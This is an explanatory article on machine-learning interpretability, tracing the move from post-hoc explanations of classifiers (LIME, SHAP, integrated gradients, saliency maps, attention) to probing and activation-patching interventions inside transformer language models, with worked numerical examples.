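# From explaining trained classifiers to intervening inside generative language models

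## How does explaining a classifier differ from intervening in a generative model?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. For most of the 2010s, researchers usually studied classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and return one label from a fixed list. They wanted to explain why the model returned a particular label. Much of the newer work concerns large language models, which write text of any length, and here researchers often intervene in the model as well. They find the numbers inside it that accompany some behaviour, change those numbers while the model is writing, and examine the resulting text.

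### Classifiers and explanations after the fact

A classifier gets its behaviour from training. A program runs the model on labelled examples, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce that error. After many rounds, the developers freeze the parameters and test the model on examples they held back from training. A deep neural network may have many millions of parameters, and training does not require any of them to mean something to a person.

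A good test score may not measure everything people care about. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The pattern was real because doctors had treated the asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had lowered these patients' risk. Accuracy on the old records would not have revealed the problem, so someone had to look at what the model had learned.

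Lipton separates two things that people mean when they call a model interpretable. One is transparency, or how the model works. In the strictest sense, a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time (simulatability). Less strictly, each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning (decomposability). Transparency may also lie in the training procedure, as when mathematicians can prove that training a linear model always converges on one solution. A short decision tree that a nurse could follow with a pencil is interpretable by design in the first two senses. Lipton argues that linear models do not automatically qualify, because one with enough heavily engineered inputs is impossible for a person to follow and may be harder to step through than a compact neural network.

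A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, without changing the model. A second model may write a justification in words, or a program may retrieve the training cases that most resemble the new one. For images, the common choice was the saliency map, which shades each pixel according to how strongly a small change in it would affect the score of the chosen label. LIME and Shapley values, two widely used ways of scoring a model's inputs, are also post-hoc methods.

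Explaining a trained classifier lets developers keep their most accurate model, but the explanation may not match the model's computation. Lipton notes that a saliency map holds only for the exact input, and that moving a single pixel may give a very different map. His larger worry is that people will tune explanations until they satisfy whoever asked for them. He compares this to admissions officers who attributed their choices to "leadership" when that explanation disguised racial or gender discrimination.

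### How a transformer writes a sentence

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are neural networks that work on tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For example, if each word is one token, the model receives the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" as five tokens.

The model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the starting state of that token's residual stream, the running record that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, laid the groundwork for describing transformers this way. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, simplified a little, layer *l* turns the state *x*ˡ into

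*x*ˡ⁺¹ = *x*ˡ + attention(*x*ˡ) + feedforward(*x*ˡ + attention(*x*ˡ))

The feed-forward block works on each token separately, while the attention block moves information between tokens. Attention computes a weight for every token up to the current one and brings over a mixture of information from their vectors in proportion to those weights. A mask stops it from using later tokens. In the example, the next word should agree with the plural "keys", not with "cabinet", which comes right before it. The model predicts the next word from the vector at "cabinet", and only attention can bring information about the plural there from the second position.

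Each block adds its result to the state it receives, so the final state is the sum of the starting vector and every block's result. Researchers can therefore ask how much each component contributed to a prediction. The numbers in the state for one token at one layer are called activations.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "cabinet" by an output matrix, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the vocabulary held only "are", "is" and "were", with scores of 4, 2 and 1. The output distribution would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. A sampling rule picks one token, say "are", and the program appends it to the text. The model runs again on six tokens to produce "missing", then on seven to produce a full stop. This continues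 until the model outputs a token that marks the end.

A single pass through a generative model is a kind of classification, with the vocabulary as the list of labels. Generation differs because it repeats this step, adding each chosen token to the next input. Many older explanation methods were built to explain a single decision, not a long chain of them. Calderon and Reichart (2024) note this mismatch in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*.

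### Where researchers can read and where they can write

Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can pause the calculation between two layers and copy the vector at any token. To read it, they might train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the vector at "cabinet" whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural. Or they might use the logit lens, which multiplies the vector from a middle layer by the output matrix, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the tokens that score highest. Neither method changes what the model writes.

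Researchers can also change the vector at the same point in the calculation. They can set it to zero, replace it with the matching vector from another sentence (activation patching), or add a chosen direction to it (steering). *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) includes this distinction between observation and intervention in its classification of methods. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes the same distinction and warns that probing detects information the model may never use. It adds that steering changes behaviour without retraining, but that how well its effects generalise is unclear.

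If researchers change the vector at "cabinet" after layer 10, the first ten layers and all earlier tokens are unaffected. All later layers at "cabinet" compute from the altered vector, and attention can carry the change to later tokens. Suppose the edit weakens whatever carries the plural, so that the score for "are" drops from 4 to 1 and the score for "were" drops from 1 to −2, while the score for "is" stays at 2. The probability of "is" is now about 72%. If the sampling rule picks it, the model continues from "The keys to the cabinet is", even if the researchers remove the edit immediately.

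*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) describes an experiment of this type that Ferrando and Costa-Jussà ran on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. They found components that handle subject-verb agreement in both English and Spanish. When they pushed the activations for Spanish sentences in the direction of the English ones, the predicted verb changed its number.

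### What changes when the goal is a change in behaviour

| | Explaining a classifier's label | Intervening in a generative model |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers study | One label for one input | Text of open length |
| When they act | After the prediction, with the model left alone | During the run, between layers |
| What counts as success | An account that convinces its audience | A change in behaviour that matches a prediction |
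| Who uses the result | Doctors, applicants, auditors, regulators | Mostly developers and researchers with access to the model's internals |

The third row matters most. People can find a false explanation convincing, so their conviction is weak evidence about the model. Making an edit, however, can show that a prediction about its effect was wrong. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) use such predictions to test whether an explanation is faithful. Researchers intervene on the components it names, and the targeted computation should change as predicted while unrelated behaviour stays intact. The paper also calls for comparing the results with ordinary alternatives such as prompting, because a method that beats only other interpretability methods may still be useless in practice.

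The table makes the distinction look cleaner than it is. Research on explanations also tests faithfulness. Of the 617 recent papers on explainability that Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed in *Position*, 56% reported experiments of this type. Only 11% reported a study with human users, even though explanations are supposed to help people. Orgad and colleagues point out that many studies of language models cover only a single next-token prediction. In such a study the model does not go on to generate a longer text, so the researchers are in effect analysing a classifier with a very long list of labels.

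Access to the model largely determines who uses the results. A patient or a loan applicant wants the reason for one decision and has no use for a vector from layer 10. Most interventions also require the model's weights and activations, which companies keep private for many leading models. An outside auditor who can only send text to such a model and read the reply cannot perform these interventions.

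### How far the field has moved

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) compares the change to an earlier one in psychology. Behaviourists in the 1950s held that stimulus and response were enough to explain human conduct. In the 1960s cognitive scientists turned to mental representations and the processing behind them, partly because behaviourism could not account for language learning or working memory. On this account, saliency maps are the behaviourist phase of deep learning, since they relate inputs to outputs without examining the processing in between. Newer work studies which properties a model represents, which the paper calls semantic interpretation, and which operations it performs on them, which it calls algorithmic interpretation. Davies and Khakzar do not think the second phase should replace the first. A hospital still needs to know why a model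 gave a particular output, and some saliency methods already use internal activations to find the relevant part of an image.

The analogy fits computer vision better than it fits language. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that in 2020 machine learning mostly meant image classification and interpretability mostly meant saliency. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of a network's internal circuits from saliency methods. But researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been training probes on hidden states since about 2016, and some had checked their findings by intervening on neurons before Olah coined the term. What looks like a change of method is partly the result of vision researchers turning to language models around 2021, when NLP researchers were already studying the internals of those models.

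Counts of papers are firmer evidence, though none measures the shift directly. Calderon and Reichart retrieved 14,676 papers from Semantic Scholar and used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to select those about interpretability for text, based on titles and abstracts. This left 2,009 papers from 2015 to 2024, which they sorted by method using the same model. One of the two researchers checked 100 by hand and agreed with more than 90% of the labels. Within NLP, the share of papers on feature attribution, the family of methods that score inputs, fell from about 45% in 2017 to about 30% in 2024.

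Over the same years, natural language explanations, in which a model gives its own reasons in words, rose from about 10% to about 25%. Most of the lost share did not go to work on internals. Probing and mechanistic interpretability stood at about 12% each, and only 5.2% of the NLP papers used a method based on causal inference. In fields outside NLP, such as medicine and social science, papers that explained internal components were about a fifth as common as within NLP. Up to the middle of 2024, the clearest trend among these papers was a shift from one way of explaining outputs to another.

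Later counts also show research shifting toward models' internals. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a similar procedure on papers from three large machine-learning conferences, most recently ICLR 2025. Concept-based methods, which include sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into nameable parts), made up 31% of the papers, mechanistic interpretability 19% and attribution 18%, with some overlap between categories. The mechanistic share rose from one year to the next at all three conferences, from 18% to 23% at NeurIPS, from 8% to 17% at ICML and from 20% to 30% at ICLR. Attribution's share fell at NeurIPS and held steady at the other two. These figures cover vision as well as language, so they do not continue Calderon and Reichart's series. Moshkovitz and colleagues' extra sample from ACL 2025, the main NLP conference, is a closer match. In that sample, 27% of the interpretability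 papers were mechanistic and 9% were about attribution. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability across three venues in 2025 and reported that the topic had grown 3.7 times.

A mechanistic paper does not have to change anything in a model. Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles, published up to July 2025, on what transformers learn about grammar, and found that only 19% used interventions. More than half of the results came from BERT and its variants, which fill in missing words rather than writing text from left to right. Zhang and colleagues similarly criticize earlier surveys for treating the study of model internals as an observational science.

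Post-hoc explanation remains the larger field by some measures. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 1,963 publications from 2024 under "explainable artificial intelligence" in the Web of Science database and 23 under "mechanistic interpretability". The second number is certainly too low, because much of that work appears on blogs and many relevant papers never use the term. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 34 practitioners described a recent project with an explanation method. Of these, 70.6% had used feature attribution and 11.8% had used mechanistic interpretability. Most of them worked at universities, so the survey gives little idea of what goes on inside AI companies.

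## How did after-the-fact explanations work, and where did they fail?

Feature attribution, the kind of post-hoc explanation that practitioners use most, scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a prediction. The parts may be entries on a loan application, patches of a photograph or words in a review. LIME, Shapley values and gradients are the best-known methods, and most of the later criticism concerns these methods.

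### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs nothing from a classifier except its answers. Suppose a classifier has labelled a photograph "wolf". LIME works in four steps:

1. Cut the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make thousands of copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and record the classifier's probability of "wolf" for every copy.
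3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the patches present, using only a handful of patches.

The patches with the largest positive coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

where *f* is the classifier, *z* runs over the altered copies and π(*z*) is the weight. The linear model has to match the classifier only near this one photograph. Even there it may fail. Ribeiro and colleagues note that greying out patches could never reveal a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", and that a function may curve too sharply for any straight-line approximation.

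"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested whether explanations help people notice a bad model by deliberately training one. The 20 training photographs were chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" whenever it found snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course then saw ten predictions. Eight were right, one husky in snow was labeled a wolf, and one wolf without snow was labeled a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

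That is a big shift for a small group, but no comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations. Another of their experiments, closer to a real mistake, used a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and scored 94% on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, nearly always on the atheist side. Its accuracy on web pages about religion was 57.3%. A version trained without many of these accidental clues scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Crowd workers who compared explanations from the two versions usually picked the one that did better on the web pages, even though its held-out accuracy was lower.

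### Shapley values: averaging over every order

LIME's choice of weights is a rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted scores with a firmer basis and took them from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In their method, SHAP, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. The score of feature *i* is

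φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *M* is the number of features, the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the proportion of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. If the features are revealed one at a time, the formula gives the change in the prediction when feature *i* is revealed, averaged over all orderings.

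Take a loan model with two features. It predicts a 20% chance of repayment when it has no information, 50% from income alone, 30% from credit history alone and 90% from both. With two features there are two orders, so each weight is ½:

- Income: ½ × (50 − 20) + ½ × (90 − 30) = 45 points
- Credit history: ½ × (30 − 20) + ½ × (90 − 50) = 25 points

The scores add up to 70, the difference between 20 and 90. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that always add up in this way, give a missing feature a score of zero, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values with the right weights.

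Meeting the guarantee exactly requires evaluating every subset of features. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so in practice programs evaluate a sample. Most models also cannot run with a feature missing, so programs usually fill the gap with values from other people's records. This treats the features as independent and can produce impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old applicant with thirty years of employment.

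### Gradients: follow the slope

A faster method is available if the network's internals are accessible. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made saliency maps from the derivative of a label's score with respect to every pixel. Close to a given image, the network behaves roughly like a linear model with these derivatives as its coefficients. One backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training, computes all of them.

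The slope at a single point can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient method gives *x* no credit, although *x* is the only input and moved the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input *x*′, such as a black image, and averages the slopes along the straight line from there to the real input:

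IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope, ½, by the distance travelled, 2, gives the correct score of 1. The scores always add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. Approximating them takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

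Integrated gradients and Shapley values both have this adding-up property, but they can still disagree. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the path. Shapley values give each number ½, because raising only one of them from the baseline leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

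### Maps of a scrambled network

A saliency map that reflects what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and recomputing the maps at each stage. The maps changed for plain gradients and for GradCAM, which takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer. They stayed almost the same for guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and for its combination with GradCAM.

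Integrated gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, but the ranking of the signed scores stopped correlating with the original ranking almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the input's shape appears regardless of what the network computes. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced images that looked much like some of the saliency maps.

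The conclusions about particular methods are less certain than they first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, found that the outcome of the checks depends on the data and the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. But judging a map by eye is still unreliable, because a network with random weights can produce a plausible picture.

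### Innocent explanations for biased models

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, considered how a company might deceive a customer who uses LIME or SHAP to check a discriminatory model before buying it. Both methods rely on the model's outputs for altered inputs that often look nothing like real cases. Fair outputs on those inputs are therefore weak evidence that the model treats real people fairly.

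The researchers built classifiers that decided only by race or gender, then disguised them. One dataset covered 6,172 defendants in Florida and their scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The others covered crime in US communities and credit in Germany. The table shows the share of held-out cases in which the explanation ranked a harmless feature first instead of the one that decided the outcome.

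| Dataset | What the classifier used | LIME misled | SHAP misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% |

Disguising a classifier against SHAP changed some of its decisions. The classifiers disguised against LIME made the same decisions as the undisguised ones in every held-out case, while those disguised against SHAP agreed in only 75% to 91% of cases. Even so, an auditor who has only these explanations cannot clear a model whose supplier has a reason to cheat.

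### Is attention an explanation?

Many text classifiers were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with an attention layer that gave each word a weight. These weights looked like a ready-made explanation, and papers often displayed them as a heatmap of the words that mattered.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. They used a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings agree and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. It was about 0.65 on both for a simpler model that averages its word vectors without reading them in order. In one hostile film review, the heatmap highlighted "waste". They then found a different set of weights that highlighted "was" but left the model's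 output at 0.01, firmly negative, so the same prediction had two conflicting explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding of weak correlations but rejected the argument from altered weights. They argued that a model computes its attention with parameters learned jointly with its other parameters, so weights set by hand for each review do not come from any trained model. Even if other weights would have given the same answer, the model's own weights may still be *an* explanation, though not the only one.

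They also tested models with attention forced to be uniform. On two news datasets, F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, barely changed (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them). Attention could not explain much there because the model did not need it. Next they gave the original model's learned attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. For predicting diabetes from hospital notes, this network scored 0.404 with uniform weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the original model's weights. It scored only 0.503 with weights from a model trained to imitate the original's predictions using different attention. On a second medical task, however, these alternative weights did as well as the originals.

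The learned weights therefore carry information about which words are useful, but this does not show which words caused a particular prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also changed attention weights in trained classifiers. They concluded that attention predicts importance noisily and is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". Both sides of this dispute were already intervening in models, because they tested a claim about an internal quantity by changing it and measuring the output.

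### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit for a whole class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whereas the failures so far might be faults of particular methods or datasets. Methods in this class are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

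The theorem concerns questions about what would happen if a feature changed a little, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chances. It assumes that the feature can vary within a neighbourhood of its current value, and that some of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the family of possible models can combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models cannot.

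An example with one feature, income, shows why the result holds. Two loan models both give an applicant a 60% chance, and both average 40% over the baseline. Completeness then requires income to get a score of 20 points in both. Yet near this applicant, the first model may rise with income and the second may fall, as long as their behaviour further away keeps both averages at 40%. The score therefore doesn't show whether a small rise in income would help or hurt the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this is possible for any score and any pair of local behaviours. No rule for reading the scores can therefore guarantee better results than guessing. Its rate of correct "yes" answers and its rate of correct "no" answers, each taken for the worst-case model, add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

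They also looked at averages, since a worst case may not be typical. For a family of simple polynomials, the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They then trained networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images, where SHAP and integrated gradients also came close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on the simpler tables, but no method did much better than chance on images. The theorem does not rule out plain gradients, which are correct if the change in the feature is small enough. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring features in groups.

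Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then querying the model many times. For example, to learn whether a higher income would help, one can raise the income in the input and run the model.

### Interpretable by design

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued against using such explanations where lives or liberty are at stake. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, making the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a person facing a parole board cannot know whether theirs is one of them. An explanation may also match the model's predictions but arrive at them differently. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS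 did too. Rudin replied that COMPAS may not use race at all beyond its correlation with age and criminal record. Saliency maps leave out even more information. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially identical.

Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read. An algorithm called CORELS searches for the list of if-then rules with the best balance of accuracy and length. On the Florida data it found three rules, which predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. By Rudin's account, these rules are as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of these entries, over half of all forms contain an error. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes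 decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

The usual reply is that no such model exists for hard tasks. Ribeiro and colleagues had already remarked that a linear model with five to ten features is unsuitable for text. Rudin concedes that interpretable models require expertise and sometimes very hard computations, and that deep networks brought major gains in computer vision. But she maintains that designers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) adds that many supposedly interpretable designs later turned out not to give faithful explanations.

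Rudin's argument for interpretable models is strong when the data is a table whose columns have clear meanings, such as age and prior offences. It was much less useful to someone who needed a program to translate or write text. No short list of rules does either, so people who wanted to understand such a program had to study the black box.

### From one label to a thousand tokens

Attribution methods carry over to language models in principle, because each step of generation is a classification over the vocabulary. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applies an ordinary classifier method at every step and uses the results as units for explaining the whole output. The number of scores is a problem, however, because scoring every earlier token at every step gives almost a million scores for a prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 1,000.

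One way to shrink the problem is to treat the entire answer as a single outcome. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) adds up the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens,

log P(*y*₁ | *x*) + log P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

and measures how much each token of the prompt *x* contributes to the total. This gives one score per prompt token, by whichever attribution method the researcher prefers. But it explains one exact wording. An answer that made the same point in other words would have a different total, and the sum does not separate the sentence that mattered from the polite phrases around it.

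A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so it is clear what an explanation is about, but with free text someone has to decide what to explain. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) discusses a model that writes the French word "noir" for the English "black". If the question is where the meaning came from, the explanation should point to "black". If the question is why this token came next, the correct answer may be the French words already written. Integrated gradients give a different attribution map for each question, even though the model, prompt and output are the same. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) finds no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text, and notes that existing applications depend on standardised formats or known correct answers.

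Outsiders without access to a model's gradients or attention weights can use only methods that alter the prompt and run the model again. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes the computation these methods require for generated text as prohibitive. It proposes a surrogate that requires less computation, works with sentences and needs no access to the model's internals. Such work could help someone investigating a harmful answer find which part of the prompt triggered it.

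In the newsgroup experiment, explanations led to a better model. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning marked words that the classifier should ignore, and the researchers deleted those words and retrained it. After a series of three rounds, which took about eleven minutes of work, the classifier did much better on the religion web pages. This worked because each word was a separate input that the classifier could do without. Developers cannot remove a common word from a language model just because it contributed to one bad answer, since the model needs the same word for many harmless ones. The user can rephrase the prompt, but the scores do not identify anything inside the model that a developer could change.

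## How did researchers move from reading representations to testing them?

Researchers had to learn what a language model's activations represent before they could find something inside it to change. They usually used probes, which can show that the activations contain a piece of information but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, they also began changing the activations.

### Training a probe

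Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the fifth layer of a model separates nouns from verbs. She runs the model on sentences that linguists have tagged, saves the layer's vector for every word, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the tag from the vector. If the probe tags words correctly in new sentences, the vectors carry information about parts of speech. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the vector by one matrix and picks the tag with the highest score. Other probes are small neural networks with a hidden layer.

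*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) warns that a probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. Probes do fairly well even on the activations of networks with random weights. A flexible probe can also learn the task on its own. Because the vector usually still identifies the word, a probe with enough training data can memorise each word's tag.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes memorise. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, so that "dog" might get tag 12 in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

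The vectors came from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Accuracy and selectivity can also lead to different conclusions about a model. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

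Researchers still use such controls. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the standard answer to the memorising problem. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) reached almost 100%, while control probes with shuffled labels stayed at 50%. However, the control relies on the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags and that the model's representations contribute nothing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because its method scored 74.5% on random tags, even though another test in the paper had ranked it the most selective.

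### Present, but is it used?

Even when a probe is perfectly selective, its accuracy doesn't show what the model does with the vector because, as Belinkov points out, researchers train the probe separately from the model. He describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which every training example had the same value of some property, which made the property useless for the model's task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations.

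The natural way to test a representation is to change the activations and watch the output. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a recurrent network trained on Amazon reviews that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. By fixing the unit's value while the network was writing, they could choose the review's tone. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues date the start of the current wave of causal work to 2017 and 2018. Their early examples include research in which experimenters forced individual units on or off in generative adversarial networks, which produce images. Other researchers soon made similar changes to neurons in translation models.

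Giulianelli and colleagues connected this approach to probing in 2018. As Belinkov describes it, they trained a probe to predict whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, then used the probe's gradients to adjust the language model's activations. The adjustments barely affected the model's predictions on ordinary text but improved them on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. They concluded that probes can find features that a model uses.

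*Amnesic Probing* (2020), by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, took the opposite route and deleted information. For a property with two values, a linear probe amounts to a direction *w* in activation space. If *w* has length 1, the edit

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*) *w*

removes from the vector *h* everything that lies along *w*. A new probe may still find the property elsewhere in the vector, so the researchers trained another one, removed its direction too, and repeated the process. Then they measured how well the model still predicted words. Some properties that probes could read easily, such as parts of speech or syntactic relations, might be expected to matter a great deal. In fact high probe accuracy did not reliably go with a large drop in the model's performance.

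Giulianelli and colleagues found a case where the model used the information the probe had found, and Elazar and colleagues showed that this does not hold in general. These conclusions are compatible, although Belinkov sets them against each other. Repeating the deletion is important because a model that still works after losing one direction may be using the same information from another. For this reason, *Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a model depends on the information.

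### Total, direct and indirect effects

Deleting a property from a whole layer is a coarse intervention. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) wanted to measure how much of an effect passes through a single neuron or attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block). They borrowed a framework from medical statistics. Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which statisticians call the mediator. In a language model, a change to the input takes the place of the drug, and the neuron or head takes the place of the aspirin.

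Their subject was gender bias. For "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio *y* of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, and *y* rose to 13.1. They defined three effects, each as a proportional change in *y*:

- Total effect: change "nurse" to "man" and let the whole model respond. Here this is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.
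- Direct effect: change the word, but hold the mediator at the value it had for "nurse".
- Indirect effect: leave "nurse" in place, but set the mediator to the value it takes for "man".

Researchers can run a model on the same sentence under every condition, whereas doctors have to compare groups of patients because they can't give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time.

A version of GPT-2 small with random weights had a total effect of 0.12 on sentences about occupations, compared with 112 for the trained version, so the bias came from training. On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, changing 10 of the model's 144 attention heads produced as large an indirect effect as changing all of them, partly because many of the other 134 reduced the effect. The first six of these 10 heads were in two middle layers. For neurons, by contrast, the effects were strongest in the word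 embeddings and the first layer.

### Patching one fact, step by step

Measuring an indirect effect requires copying an activation from one run into another, which is activation patching. Take the prompt "The Louvre is in the city of", with invented probabilities:

1. Clean run. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 80%. The program saves all the activations.
2. Corrupted run. The program adds random noise to the starting vectors of "The Louvre", so the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about. The probability of "Paris" falls to 5%.
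3. Restored run. The program repeats the corrupted run with the same noise. After layer 15, it replaces the vector at the last token of "Louvre" with the one it saved from the clean run, and the later layers continue from there. The probability of "Paris" rises to 50%.

The total effect of the noise is 80 − 5 = 75 points, and the indirect effect through this one vector is 50 − 5 = 45 points. Dividing them gives the recovery:

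recovery = (*P*restored − *P*corrupted) / (*P*clean − *P*corrupted) = 45 / 75 = 60%

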